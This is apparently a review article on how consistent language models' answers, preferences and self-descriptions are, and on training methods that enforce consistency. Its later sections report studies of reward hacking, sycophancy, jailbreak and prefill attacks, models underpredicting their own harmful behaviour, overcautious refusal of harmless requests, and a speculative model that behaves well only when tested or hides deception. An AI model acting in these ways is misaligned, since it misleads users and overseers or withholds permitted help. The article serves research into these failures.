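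Prices allow a more exact test. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a customer and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. One kind of question asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other described two offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make them equally attractive. If U is the most the customer would pay, and items x and y cost p and q, the second answer should be

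$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for flight X and $400 for flight Y. If X costs $220 and Y costs $360, X leaves her $80 better off and Y only $40. When asked to compare the offers directly, the model should therefore answer that Y would need to be $40 cheaper to match X.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. Depending on the model, 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons showed a statistically significant mismatch. They also fitted a single set of values to each model's answers. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant mismatches but the largest hotel error, probably because its answers varied more between attempts, which makes a mismatch harder to detect.

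A gap of a few dollars on a flight hardly matters, but in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers. In those cases, a shopping assistant's recommendation would depend on how its software phrased the question. The test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the customer, so it doesn't apply to anyone on a tight budget. It also concerns the preferences of a person described to the model, not the model's own.

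### Languages and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also translated their questions between English and Chinese, German and Japanese. They kept the country in each question the same, because "Should the government allow this?" could otherwise refer to the US government in English and the Chinese government in Chinese. The larger models' answers were relatively consistent across languages, in line with the earlier finding that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar in seven languages. The four languages Moore and colleagues used all have plenty of training text, so models may be less consistent in languages that have little.

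A difference between a model's answers in two languages is harmless if the translation changed the question or the model only adjusted its formality. A model that supported a specific American law in English but opposed it in Chinese would be inconsistent.

Much less is known about drift over a long conversation. Moore and colleagues suspect that long conversations could shift models' answers dramatically, but they did not test this. Ford's team asked each question in a new conversation.

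Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that asking related questions in the same chat biases the results, because a model's answers often stay consistent with what it has already said. Contradictions between separate chats may therefore disappear within one chat. The same tendency could make an early mistake persist. But some ordinary conversations reduce consistency by pushing a model away from its default Assistant character.

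To separate these effects, researchers could ask the same question early and late in one conversation, with unrelated talk in between, and compare both answers with those from a fresh chat. A changed answer would be harmless if the user had given a good reason for it.

### Factual claims and what they imply

Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a model that learns "A is B" from its training text often can't answer a question that starts from B. Across a large set of celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This failure of completeness probably comes from the way models learn facts from text, so it is little evidence about the effects of preference training.

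Models sometimes apply a claim much more widely. The false oven temperature that Slocum and colleagues planted in their model also affected the code and cost estimates the model produced, perhaps because the training documents were so varied.

Researchers can check a model's forecasts for contradictions before anyone knows the right answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues look for sets of probabilities that would let a trader make a guaranteed profit. One rule is that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A.

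Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of March and a 35% chance that it will do so by the end of June. Any cut by March is also a cut by June, so the second number can't be lower. If the model traded at its own probabilities, a trader could sell it a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 after a cut by March, and buy one from it for $0.35 that pays $1 after a cut by June. The trader starts with a gain of $0.05 and can't lose it:

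| First rate cut | Trader pays on March ticket | Trader collects on June ticket | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| April to June | $0 | $1 | $1.05 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

If a model's forecasts vary by five points between attempts, the difference may be only noise, which averaging repeated answers should remove. Forecasts made on different days can also reasonably differ if news arrived in between. A difference that remains after averaging, when the evidence is the same, is an error.

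Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent predictions also tended to be more accurate.

### Principles and particular cases

A model's **stated preferences** are what it says it values when asked, and its **revealed preferences** are the values implied by its choices in concrete cases. Gu and colleagues put 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then gave both models specific scenarios. The share of answers favoring a given principle changed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini.

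Some of these changes aren't inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, but it wouldn't swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although a person can consistently accept sacrificing one life to save five and refuse to sacrifice two.

In another case, GPT-4.1 answered that pay should depend on contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less demanded an equal bonus, the model wrote that he wanted to maximize his pay. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's position, the model wrote that performance is hard to measure. This shift is harder to excuse, because only the person who stood to benefit had changed. The average shift includes both kinds of case, so it overstates how often the models were truly inconsistent.

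The result also depends on whether models may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then inferred from 3,000 dilemmas which values guided the models' choices. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the value rankings from its abstract answers and its dilemma choices had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and the researchers ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

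Forcing a model to rank values it has no firm view on can therefore create an apparent gap between its stated values and its choices. A model can decline to rank honesty above privacy in general and still favor honesty in one case without contradicting itself. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. Correlations between stated values and choices then fell to near zero or below, but too few choices remained for these figures to mean much.

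The preferences a model shows in its choices may not affect how hard it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a test in which seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Winning would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges that couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since what they wrote when told directly to try hard beat what they wrote under the ordinary prompt in 76.8% of comparisons.

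This kind of gap may even be desirable. A good translator, for example, works equally hard whichever charity the client supports. The models' preferences may still matter in some cases. The same study found that models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and it cites work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' advice about donations.

Games give more direct evidence of a mismatch between models' answers and actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Nothing follows the last round, so planning for later moves can't explain the error.

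### What models say about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They ran nine evaluations of behaviors such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure on 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each school or professional subject when a user pushed back, and asked it to predict those rates.

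They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general." If models know something special about themselves, their answers about themselves should be more accurate than these general ones. They weren't:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
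| The model, after seeing them, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, after seeing them, each about itself | 0.35 |

The first-person wording did have one clear effect. When asked about harmful behavior from a description alone, models predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. A slightly wrong guess about which subject causes more trouble is harmless, but some errors were flat denials, such as Llama 3.3 70B's prediction that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

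Other recent tests also find weak self-knowledge, although some of the results are less severe. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick from a list how they typically behave on everyday agent tasks. Their picks matched their most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guesses. A model could beat chance by knowing how AI agents usually behave, so this result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's.

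*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of their traits and human ratings of their behavior. Human and AI raters' scores correlated at 0.51, so poor measurement doesn't fully explain the low correlation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for some traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the corresponding behavior.

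In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% by chance.

This standard is questionable, because a model needn't share human patterns to describe itself accurately. For example, a model could accurately call itself extraverted and still avoid risks in a card game. In a second experiment, which avoids part of this problem, instructing models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

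### Developers' written rules

Developers also describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a model from each company judged its own answers against that company's rules, Anthropic's rated 82% of them compliant, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions meant to draw out both good and bad answers. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot described in 2022, so there was less reason to expect a newer Google model to follow them.

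Some violations were harmless or better than compliance. One OpenAI rule requires a model to prevent imminent harm but allows only generic advice and a disclaimer. The AI judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. In that case, the wording of the rule needs fixing.

In a newer test by OpenAI itself, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to check whether models follow the company's rules. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so it may have favored its own. Part of the improvement is probably due to OpenAI changing the rules after it trained the older models. The test doesn't yet cover long conversations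 or agents.

### How consistent are people?

Few of these studies include people for comparison. Moore and colleagues recruited 165 participants and gave them either reworded questions or several questions on one topic. People's average inconsistency within a topic was 0.29 and Llama 3's was 0.19, on a scale where a complete reversal between two yes-or-no questions scores 0.46. The researchers conclude that large models are at least as consistent as people.

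However, the comparison favors the models, because the researchers recorded a person's answer as yes or no but used a model's probability for each option. A person who switches from yes to no scores the full 0.46, while a model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes scores only 0.07, even though its most likely answer has also switched. Sampling one answer per question from the model would be fairer.

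Han and colleagues rely on earlier findings about people instead of testing new participants. The psychometric study used people only to rate the models' behavior. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, but they note that a question's framing also affects how much people say they would pay. They propose giving people the same questions to see whether models are any worse. Without such comparisons, a failed consistency test can show that a model is unreliable for some purpose, but not that it is less consistent than the person it might replace.

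### Before and after alignment training

Most of these results come from finished models, so they can't show whether preference training caused the inconsistency. Three of the studies also tested pretrained versions, with mixed results.

Moore and colleagues found that pretrained models were generally more consistent than models that had also been through alignment training. Llama 3's average inconsistency within a topic was 0.12 before this training and 0.19 after. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that training gave it conflicting views, because training that only made a hesitant model more decisive would also raise its score. A model whose answers move from 95% yes to 5% yes scores 0.38, while one that moves from 60% to 40% scores 0.07.

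Nair and Wang, by contrast, found that short and long answers agreed modestly better after alignment training. Agreement between long answers of different lengths didn't reliably improve. Mistral 7B, the one model family whose developers had used only instruction tuning, showed little consistency, but one family isn't enough evidence that the lack of preference training was responsible.

Han and colleagues found that alignment training reduced the variability of models' descriptions of themselves by 40% to 45%. They conclude that such training creates an illusion of coherence. But they tested behavior only after alignment training, so they can't say whether the gap between how models describe themselves and how they act was smaller before it.

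None of the three isolates the effect of RLHF, because the finished versions had also had instruction tuning or other training. As an explanation, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that pretraining supplies plenty of text about how AI assistants behave, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

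## Training models to be consistent

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for giving answers that agree with each other. **Consistency training** rewards or enforces this agreement, usually without correct answers from an outside source. This avoids the expense of obtaining those answers, but it can also reward consistent mistakes as much as consistently correct answers.

### Three ways to use φ

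The consistency function φ gives a group of related answers 0 if they fit together and −1 if they don't. Let L(θ) be an ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ and L(θ).

**A hard constraint** accepts only models that never contradict themselves:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi]=0$$

Gradient training can't easily enforce a rule that a model's answers must not conflict. Developers would instead apply the rule while the model is in use, by drawing several sets of answers and discarding any set whose answers conflict.

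**An added term** puts a price λ on each contradiction, and reinforcement learning can then use φ as a reward:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

**Moving toward the nearest consistent distribution** means finding the distribution q, among the set Q of consistent ones, that is closest to the model's own distribution p_θ, and pulling the model toward it:

$$\max_\theta\;\Big[L(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\Big]$$

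In practice, the model answers related prompts, a filter keeps the answers that agree, and developers fine-tune the model on them.

The added term is easy to try on the café owner and the union organizer. Raters favored "many jobs lost" for the owner and "few" for the organizer, and β was 0.5. With the new term, the best policies are:

| λ | Owner hears "many" | Organizer hears "many" | Answers agree |
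|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 26% | 39% |
| 1 | 99% | 88% | 87% |

At λ = 1, a mirror-image policy that usually tells both users "few" gets the same score. The added term makes the answers agree, but it provides no information about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate.

φ also cannot be the whole objective, because a model that answers "It depends" to everything never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues suggest either training for consistency alongside an objective that rewards helpful, specific answers, or adding consistency training at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the existing model.

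### The same answer with and without a misleading cue

**Bias-augmented consistency training** trains a model to ignore cues that shouldn't affect its answer. Suppose a model can find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, but agrees with a user who suggests 14. Researchers record the model's answer to the question alone, then add the user's suggestion to the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer.

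Chua and colleagues introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others not included in the training. The method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, the options in a multiple-choice question always appear in some order.

**Activation consistency training** matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers. If h is the activity at one of the model's N layers, training minimizes the average squared difference between the two prompts, over the text they share:

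$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{cue}}-h_\ell^{\text{plain}}\big\|^2$$

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Matching answers protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activity had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods take their training targets from the current model, so developers don't have to maintain a set of example answers that may go out of date.

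*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two other parts of the model. One version matches attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. The other matches activity inside the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Matching attention patterns cut sycophancy on one test to about 2% of its original level, averaged over five models.

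Matching answers worked better than matching internal activity when the failure developed during a response. In a prefill attack, for instance, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely." Matching answers eliminated the effect of these attacks on harmful requests, while the methods that match internal activity had almost nothing useful to compare.

Answer matching also generalized well in a test of personas. Harmless facts about Hitler's life in a prompt can lead a model to speak as Hitler. Training with answer matching on this persona alone stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 personas the researchers tested.

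Protection against one kind of failure didn't always carry over to others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, where lower numbers are better. Frustration, on a scale from 0 to 10, means responses that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work:

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration | Added compliance from prefill attacks |
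|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy, matching MLP activity | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks, matching answers | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against frustration, matching answers | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training a model to stay calm and keep helping made it much more willing to help with dangerous requests. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training carries over when two situations require the same correction and backfires when they require opposite ones. The jailbreak training is harder to interpret because it reduced sycophancy without reducing jailbreaks on this model.

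### Connected claims

**Deductive closure training** works on claims that follow from or contradict each other. Akyürek and colleagues developed it in 2024 using Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards. The model first writes claims, then lists statements that each claim implies or rules out. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no contradiction. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true.

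Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to "Country music originated in the United Kingdom," 30% to an implication, "The UK is famous for country music," and 80% to a contradictory claim, "Country music originated in the United States." If the original claim is true, the implication must be true and the contradictory claim false, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the original is false, the highest-scoring labels for the other two claims give 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the original false, even though the model gave it a 60% chance of being true.

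On a test of factual claims, this training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without outside labels. Without the step that removes contradictions, accuracy reached only 77.5%. In a set of 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the model called both claims true in 19% of pairs, down from 34%.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove a condition under which a model's own text can improve its accuracy. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 60% of the time and related questions correctly at least 80% of the time. If seeing a correct related answer raises its success rate on the original question to 75%, its accuracy can't fall, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A success rate above 75% guarantees an improvement.

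Deductive closure training helps models learn what a new fact implies, but unevenly. After ordinary fine-tuning on facts such as the name of a celebrity's mother, the model could name the child from the parent only 2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48%. When the facts linked people to descriptions, accuracy on the reversed questions rose only from 4% to 11%. The experiments covered just one layer of implications, so a contradiction several steps away could remain.

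**Mutual predictability** measures how well a model can predict each example's label from the labels of many other examples of the same task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a few random labels, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for solutions to math problems. They then add and change labels, searching for a set with high mutual predictability. They also penalize contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem correct, because otherwise labeling everything "correct" would make every label perfectly predictable. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the chosen labels.

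This worked about as well as training on the true labels when the task was checking math solutions or recognizing common misconceptions. But the method finds only distinctions that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method could not find it.

### Matching descriptions to behavior

Models often describe their own behavior inaccurately. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models to make their descriptions and behavior match. They ask a model what rule it follows for a type of request and separately give it a request of that type. A judge scores whether the stated rule fits the response. Reinforcement learning can then change the rule to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the rule, or both.

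They first tested this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. A model learned to write realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but to state the chance of heads for only half of them. For 40 of the others, the researchers rewarded it for stating a chance that matched its own flips. On the remaining ten coins, the match between its stated chances and its own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true chances for the other 90 coins scored about the same, at 0.62, though its statements were somewhat closer to the coins' true chances.

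The more realistic test used Llama 3.1 8B and requests that were often sensitive or harmful. The untrained model said it would not produce discriminatory text, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. To test for such mismatches, another model used each rule to write requests that Llama would refuse if the rule were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before its descriptions were corrected and 92% afterward.

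Changing the behavior instead cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Many users would notice that increase, though the researchers call it small. With both changes, 3.5% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 7% of harmless requests.

As a control, the researchers trained the model's responses with a judge that wasn't given the stated rules. The resulting model matched its own rules slightly better than the one trained to follow them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training descriptions and behavior together makes the descriptions more accurate, but weaker evidence that it improves behavior.

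The researchers also saw φ fail in the expected way, with models often settling on "be safe" as their rule for everything. That rule is hard to violate and nearly useless for predicting what a model will do. To prevent this, they asked for rules specifying what the model would and wouldn't write, and penalized needless refusals. They also used several judges with different ethical outlooks, who would probably disagree about a vague rule.

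### Demski's case for coherent beliefs

The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes a more ambitious approach in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. He thinks that pretrained models are excellent statistical models and that chat training damages them. If a chatbot writes a news article from 2030, nobody can tell whether it is extrapolating from real news, borrowing from science fiction or writing what would please the user.

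Demski would instead train models on text with explicit labels, such as author and date, and have them answer many kinds of queries about it. The answers should satisfy several rules:

- **Inversion:** writing a text from a date and guessing a date from a text should agree with each other.
- **Transitivity:** asking for someone's father, and then for that man's father, should give the same result as asking for the paternal grandfather.
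- **Paraphrase invariance:** a query's wording should not matter, only its meaning.

Bayes' rule expresses inversion exactly. Suppose 10% of letters come from the 1920s, and a model uses the word "wireless" in 20% of the letters it writes for that decade and 5% of those it writes for other periods. Given only that a letter contains the word, the model should assign a probability of (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 31%, to the letter being from the 1920s. If it assigns 70%, it is using different beliefs to date letters than to write them.

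Demski compares consistency to a kind of honesty, in which users know what they are getting. His example is a chatbot that summarized his brother's writing style and then used the summary to write emails that sounded nothing like his brother. Training that required summaries and writing to fit each other would have penalized this failure.

He also expects this approach to be less dangerous than reinforcement learning, but he offers no experiments. A model's probabilities could be coherent and still be wrong about the world, so the case for safety also depends on the model learning accurately from its data.

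### How far the methods reach

Most of these methods compare a narrower range of answers than global consistency requires:

| Method | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers or internal activity | One request with and without a cue | Pairs of similar prompts |
| Deductive closure training | A claim and its direct implications or contradictions | Closely connected facts |
| Mutual predictability | Labels for many examples | One task at a time |
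| Self-CTRL | A stated rule and responses to requests | One category of request at a time |
| Demski's proposal | Any queries that bear on one another | Potentially all topics, but untested |

None of the tested methods directly checks whether a model applies the same values to a tax on sugar and a tax on alcohol. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalize, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others. The transfer between biases supports this hope, but the rise in jailbreaks after frustration training shows that such generalization isn't guaranteed.

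### When consistency strengthens a flaw

Consistency training can also reinforce a bad habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 deliberately flawed models. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four flaws:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting a task's scoring, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests.
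- **Emergent misalignment:** expressing harmful views on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention ambiance.

Five of the methods fine-tune the flawed model on new answers it generates. **Self-confidence** keeps the most probable of three answers. **Diverse decoding** generates answers in three different ways and uses a separate model to choose among them. **Multi-view consistency** keeps an answer if it matches the model's answer in another format. **Self-refinement** has the model improve a draft, and **self-rewarding** has it grade its own answer. The other two methods train the model to keep its answers or internal activity the same with and without a cue.

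The table shows the average change in each flaw, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control in which four of the models trained on their own answers without any scoring, selection or refinement:

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
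| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Matching answers | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Matching internal activity | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, while sycophancy rose in about three-quarters of runs. Results varied widely between runs, so the averages are less reliable than the general pattern.

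The large effects of the two matching methods should also be interpreted cautiously. Models trained this way averaged 28% or less on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Some of them may have stopped reward hacking because they had lost most of their abilities. Gautam and colleagues found almost no loss of ability in their own experiments, so such damage isn't inevitable.

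Africa and Mani show that drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the flaw appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer shows the flaw 50% of the time. The best of three is a high-scoring answer 87.5% of the time, so it shows the flaw 57.5% of the time.

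In most of their experiments, though, the score hardly predicted the flaw, so selection should have had little effect. Drawing a single answer, which involves no selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as drawing several. The control also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs. Africa and Mani conclude that training on generated answers, which differ in style and content from the model's usual ones, explains most of the improvement.

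Sycophancy seems to have a different cause, because it barely changed in the control but rose under most methods that score, select or refine answers. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also raised it in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. That model's scores hardly predicted sycophancy either, so this result doesn't explain why selection would increase it.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle habits and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a standard pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Results from the models with 70 billion parameters offer some support. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, perhaps because larger models exploit scoring more systematically. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and ran each large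 model with only one random seed.

Earlier preference training offered some protection against increased sycophancy. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version. This may be why Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary aligned models, found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for flaws again afterward.

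### Objections and replies

Consistency training can make a model rigid by teaching it to ignore relevant information. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The version with a cue adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns, and the model learns to give the same advice with or without it. Ignoring the remark may be wise for an emergency fund, but it would be a mistake for most other investments. Pres and colleagues reply that they want to correct specific inconsistencies, not make models perfectly consistent.

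Training for consistency can also reduce **pluralism**. Because φ penalizes a model for varying its answers to a contested question, a model that always gives the most common answer gets a perfect score. Rewarding agreement between sampled answers can therefore eliminate the minority view. Developers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the answers instead. They can also define φ to allow different answers for users who have declared different values. Demski would go further and train models to reproduce the variety in their data, such as the frequencies of baby names in a given year.

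Consistency training can also make errors uniform. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method may perpetuate false claims, and that someone could use it to make misinformation more coherent. A uniform error is easier to find than one that appears only under certain wordings, but it affects more users until someone corrects it. Having people judge consistency only partly helps, because a plausible explanation can mislead them as a persuasive answer can.

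The most speculative objection is that training a model to be consistent across many settings could give it a stable picture of itself, because storing one account of what it is and how it tends to act may be more efficient than learning thousands of separate responses. Such a model might recognize when developers are testing it and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model is easier to oversee if it describes itself accurately, and that it might even report its own deceptive intentions.

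That reply holds only if training covered the behavior in question. Pres, Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that Self-CTRL may miss rare behaviors, and they did not test it on deliberately adversarial requests. A model that rarely deceived its developers could therefore learn to describe all of its behavior accurately except the deception. Africa and Mani expect deceptive scheming to be a coherent habit, and they think consistency training strengthens such habits, but they have not tested this.
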